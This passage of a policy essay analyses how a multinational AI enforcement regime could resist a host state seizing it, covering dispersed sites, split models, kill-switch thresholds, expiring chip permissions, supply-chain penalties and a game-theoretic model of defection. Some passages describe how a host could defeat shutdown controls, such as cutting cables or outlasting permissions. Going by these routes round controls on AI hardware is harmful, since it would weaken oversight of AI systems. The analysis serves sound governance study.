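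Dispersal still has some value, because the host cannot deprive the other members of the system if they keep their own copies. But it also makes theft more likely. If thieves had a 2% chance each year of copying the model from any one site, their yearly chance of succeeding at least once would be about 6% with three independent sites and 17% with nine. Dividing a uranium stockpile among nine countries left less to steal in each, whereas every site that runs the model holds a complete copy.

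The members might be able to divide the model itself among three countries. A large language model passes its calculations through a long series of layers, and each country could run a third of them. A host that seized its own site would then have only part of the model. If each trip between countries took a tenth of a second, three trips for each token would add about a minute to a 200-token alert, which would be acceptable for most enforcement work. However, any of the three hosts could stop the AI by disconnecting its site, and a host with enough chips and expertise might train replacements for the missing layers.

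### Who may use the kill switches?

Forethought proposes giving the leaders of all the founding members "access" to kill switches. This could mean that any one government can stop the machines, or that several must agree.

The table illustrates the difference for nine founders. It assumes that the host needs an hour to isolate its data centres, and that each of the other eight has a 50% chance of acting within that hour. It also assumes that each founder has a 1% chance each year of using its switch wrongly, through a mistake, a stolen code or malice.

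| Founders who must act | Chance of stopping the host in time | Chance of a wrongful shutdown each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.6% | 8.6% |
| 2 | 96.5% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 86% | Less than 0.01% |
| 6 | 14% | Almost zero |

If any one founder could shut down the whole system, the chance of at least one wrongful shutdown in ten years would be 60%. If the switches needed six founders, as decrypting the weights would under the same plan, the host would probably complete its seizure before six had acted. Requiring two or three looks much better, but these figures depend on governments acting independently. Two allies that both wanted to stop the enforcement AI could easily use their switches together.

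Limiting what each shutdown switch can do would help more than finding the ideal number of founders required to use it. Suppose the enforcement AI has complete installations in three countries, and each switch stops only one of them. Any two founders could shut down a site that its host had seized. If they abused this power, the regime would lose one site for a while but continue with the others, so a government trying to hide a forbidden training run would have to stop all three.

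Aarne and Petrie consider a broader version, in which each bloc could disable much of the others' AI hardware by refusing to license it. They don't expect the blocs to use this power regularly. It is meant to give states that are falling behind some leverage to make the leader slow down or share its technology. The United States might accept such an arrangement with China, because each could make a comparable threat against the other, but it has less reason to give New Zealand that power.

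### Machines that the host has cut off

The host state could block a remote shutdown command by cutting the cables, and it could prevent a manual shutdown by removing the foreign engineers.

The regime would therefore need machines that stop when they receive no signal. The enforcement AI could run on devices whose permission to operate expires unless renewed, like the AI chips in Aarne and Petrie's scheme. To keep the system running, the host would then have to defeat each device's clock as well as the enclosure around it. Cutting the cables would only prevent the device from receiving its next permission.

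A host planning a seizure would wait until just after the permission was renewed, so the length of the permission largely determines how long the host could use the chips. A three-month permission would give it almost three months. In that time, 100,000 seized H100 chips running at half their rated speed could perform about 385 times the computation that the treaty draft from If Anyone Builds It allows for one training run. With a one-day permission, they could perform about four times that limit.

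Daily renewal means that a broken cable or a dispute among the key holders could shut down a site within a day. With two other sites working, the regime could probably tolerate that, but not if half of its capacity was in one country and the other sites could not do the work on their own.

Expiry would not help if the other members kept renewing permission for a system that the host had secretly captured. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* emphasized danger signals that were "clear, simple, and vivid", and the regime could write such signals into its rules. If a site's cameras went dark for more than an hour, for example, or its host refused entry to a shift of foreign engineers, the regime would withhold the next permission until inspectors had returned. The other members would not have to prove what the host intended or call a vote, which the host might be able to block.

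### Chips, parts and staff

If the machines kept running, the other members would have to rely on slower pressure. Forethought lists threats they could use to get the United States to join the project. They could withhold AI chips or the lithography machines that print them, supply China instead, forbid their citizens to work on American AI projects, or close their markets to American AI products. The same measures could serve as penalties after a seizure.

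These measures would take effect at different speeds. Foreign engineers could leave on the first day, which would matter a lot if they understood parts of the system that the host's own engineers did not. AI hardware fails often enough that a shortage of spare parts would become a real problem once the host had used up its stock. Without new chips, the host would fall behind as other countries installed better ones. Withholding lithography machines would probably take the longest, because factories could keep making chips with the machines they already had.

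A host that planned ahead could delay all of this by stockpiling chips. Forethought's plan would make that easier, because it offers the United States priority access to advanced chips. The partners might promise to sell the most advanced ones only to the joint project, which would put half of them in the United States. The partners would be handing over chips they might later want to withhold, but they could keep more of their leverage by delivering chips in small batches and storing the spares in other countries.

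The members of the regime also don't control the whole supply chain, so they would need Taiwan's help to cut off new chips. But the United States could not easily replace its partners. Aarne and Petrie note that no state has a complete domestic supply chain for frontier chips, and suggest that states could deliberately keep it that way. Preserving this dependence may be worth more to the other members than a few additional votes.

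Forethought argues that the partners' threats might not need to be very credible, because its plan asks so little of the United States. That may be true while the partners are negotiating to create the project. After a seizure, they would be asking the United States to return control of a system it had just decided to take despite expecting them to retaliate.

The other members' leverage would be weakest if AI was improving very fast. Forethought considers the possibility that algorithms could become 100,000 times more efficient within a year. In that case, American data centres would already have enough chips, so a ban on new ones would hardly matter. American leaders who expected such an advance would also be willing to accept much larger losses. Supply restrictions would work better if the host had captured a specialised enforcement AI that could not speed up AI research, because the host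 would still need years of foreign chips to stay ahead.

Forethought also mentions cyber attacks, strikes on data centres and war as possible responses to an American project to build AGI alone. For most members, force is not a realistic way to recover the machines. Of the other eight founders, only Britain has nuclear weapons, and most depend on the United States for their defence. China or Russia could threaten force more credibly, but both are outside the founding group.

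### When would a state choose to defect?

All these measures aim to make seizure less attractive than staying in the agreement. Aarne and Petrie analyse that choice with a simple model in which two rival states or blocs can each keep the agreement or secretly break it. They assume that once one side discovers the other is cheating, it abandons the agreement too, and both sides race to develop AI.

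Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each side, and winning the race is worth *W*. Losing the race is worth 0, as is a catastrophe for both sides, such as a major war or the loss of control of an AI. The race ends in catastrophe with probability *d*. If it does not, the side that defected first wins with probability *p*.

| What happens | Expected payoff to the first defector | Expected payoff to the other side |
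|---|---|---|
| Both keep the agreement | 1 | 1 |
| One side defects first | *W*(1 − *d*)*p* | *W*(1 − *d*)(1 − *p*) |

A state is better off keeping the agreement if *W*(1 − *d*)*p* is less than 1, where *W* is the value of winning relative to keeping the agreement, *d* is the chance of catastrophe, and *p* is the chance that the first defector wins. Aarne and Petrie say that a 10% chance of catastrophe could be enough to hold an agreement together if *W* is at most 1.5 and *p* is at most 75%. At exactly those limits, defection is very slightly better, with an expected value of 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.75 = 1.0125. The true limit on *p* is 74%, as they say in their appendix. If *p* were 75%, the chance of catastrophe would have to be just over 11%.

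That is only a rounding error, but the result depends heavily on the numbers Aarne and Petrie chose, as they acknowledge. If winning is worth 2 instead of 1.5, the agreement fails once the first defector has a 56% chance of winning. They chose 1.5 as a compromise between states that mainly want to keep what they have, for which *W* would be close to 1, and states that value every additional resource equally, for which it might be from 2 to 10.

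Their 10% is also partly a judgement. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, the median respondent saw at least a 5% chance that AI would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Aarne and Petrie raise this to 10% because an unrestrained race should be more dangerous than AI development in general, and because the survey probably left out indirect disasters such as a great-power war. But whether a state holds back depends on its own leaders' estimate. If they put the risk at 5%, the limit on *p* falls from 74% to 70%.

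Assuming that losing is as bad as a catastrophe makes agreements look more stable than they are, as Aarne and Petrie concede. A nuclear-armed state that lost the race might still keep its territory and government. If losing were worth 0.5 instead of 0, with *W* at 1.5 and a 10% risk, the limit on *p* would fall to 61%.

### A host that already has half the machines

The dominant member would start with better odds than the equal rivals in this model. A rough way to estimate its advantage is to assume that its chance of winning equals its share of the chips that still work after the seizure. Engineers, data and speed matter too, but this assumption makes it possible to compare the measures that the other members might take.

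The last three columns show how likely a catastrophe would have to be to keep the host in the agreement.

| After the seizure | Host's chance of winning | If winning is worth 1.5 | If winning is worth 2 | If winning is worth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kill switches stop half of the host's machines | 33% | No risk needed | No risk needed | Above 0% |
| The host keeps its half and the others combine theirs | 50% | No risk needed | Above 0% | Above 33% |
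| The others can use only half of their machines | 67% | Above 0% | Above 25% | Above 50% |
| The host adds national chips equal to the whole project's | 75% | Above 11% | Above 33% | Above 56% |
| The host adds those chips and the others can use only half of theirs | 86% | Above 22% | Above 42% | Above 61% |
| The host can switch off everyone else's machines | 100% | Above 33% | Above 50% | Above 67% |

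With a 10% risk of catastrophe, holding half the machines is not enough to break the agreement if winning is worth 1.5. The host would also need national chips equal to about 93% of the project's total. If winning is worth 2, it would need national chips equal to only an eighth of that total. A value of 2 may suit a dominant member better, because a state that already had half of everything and valued it all equally could at most double its position. If winning is worth 3, half the machines are enough, since the agreement fails once the host holds 37%.

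The bottom row matters most for an enforcement AI. If a captured system could still issue valid shutdown orders, the host could disable its rivals, and dispersing the machines would achieve very little. Requiring several members' signatures on every order prevents this only if the chips that receive the orders check those signatures themselves.

The risk of catastrophe may also be lower for a dominant host than for equal rivals. Much of the danger in the model comes from racing, and a host far ahead of everyone else would be more likely to win and could develop AI more slowly. With a 90% chance of winning and a 5% risk of catastrophe, defection would have an expected value of 1.28 even if winning was worth only 1.5.

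Aarne and Petrie suggest that a leader with an 80% chance of winning might still join an agreement. But with the numbers in their example, a *W* of 1.5 and a 10% risk, the leader would not join, because defection would have an expected value of 1.08, compared with 1 for the agreement. The leader would join only if the risk were at least about 17%, or if the weaker side offered concessions, as Aarne and Petrie propose, that made the agreement at least 8% more valuable to the leader.

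Concessions to the United States would be safer in the form of money, market access or a larger share of the profits, because it would lose them by leaving. Putting more machines on American soil would also make the agreement more attractive to the United States, but would improve its chance of winning if it defected.

The other members would also have to decide whether to let a host return after a failed seizure. Aarne and Petrie think an agreement might recover from a violation if the state that cheated temporarily accepted more intrusive inspections and had not gained too large a lead. But inspections could not rule out a hidden copy of the model, so the members would also have to replace the enforcement AI with a new one.
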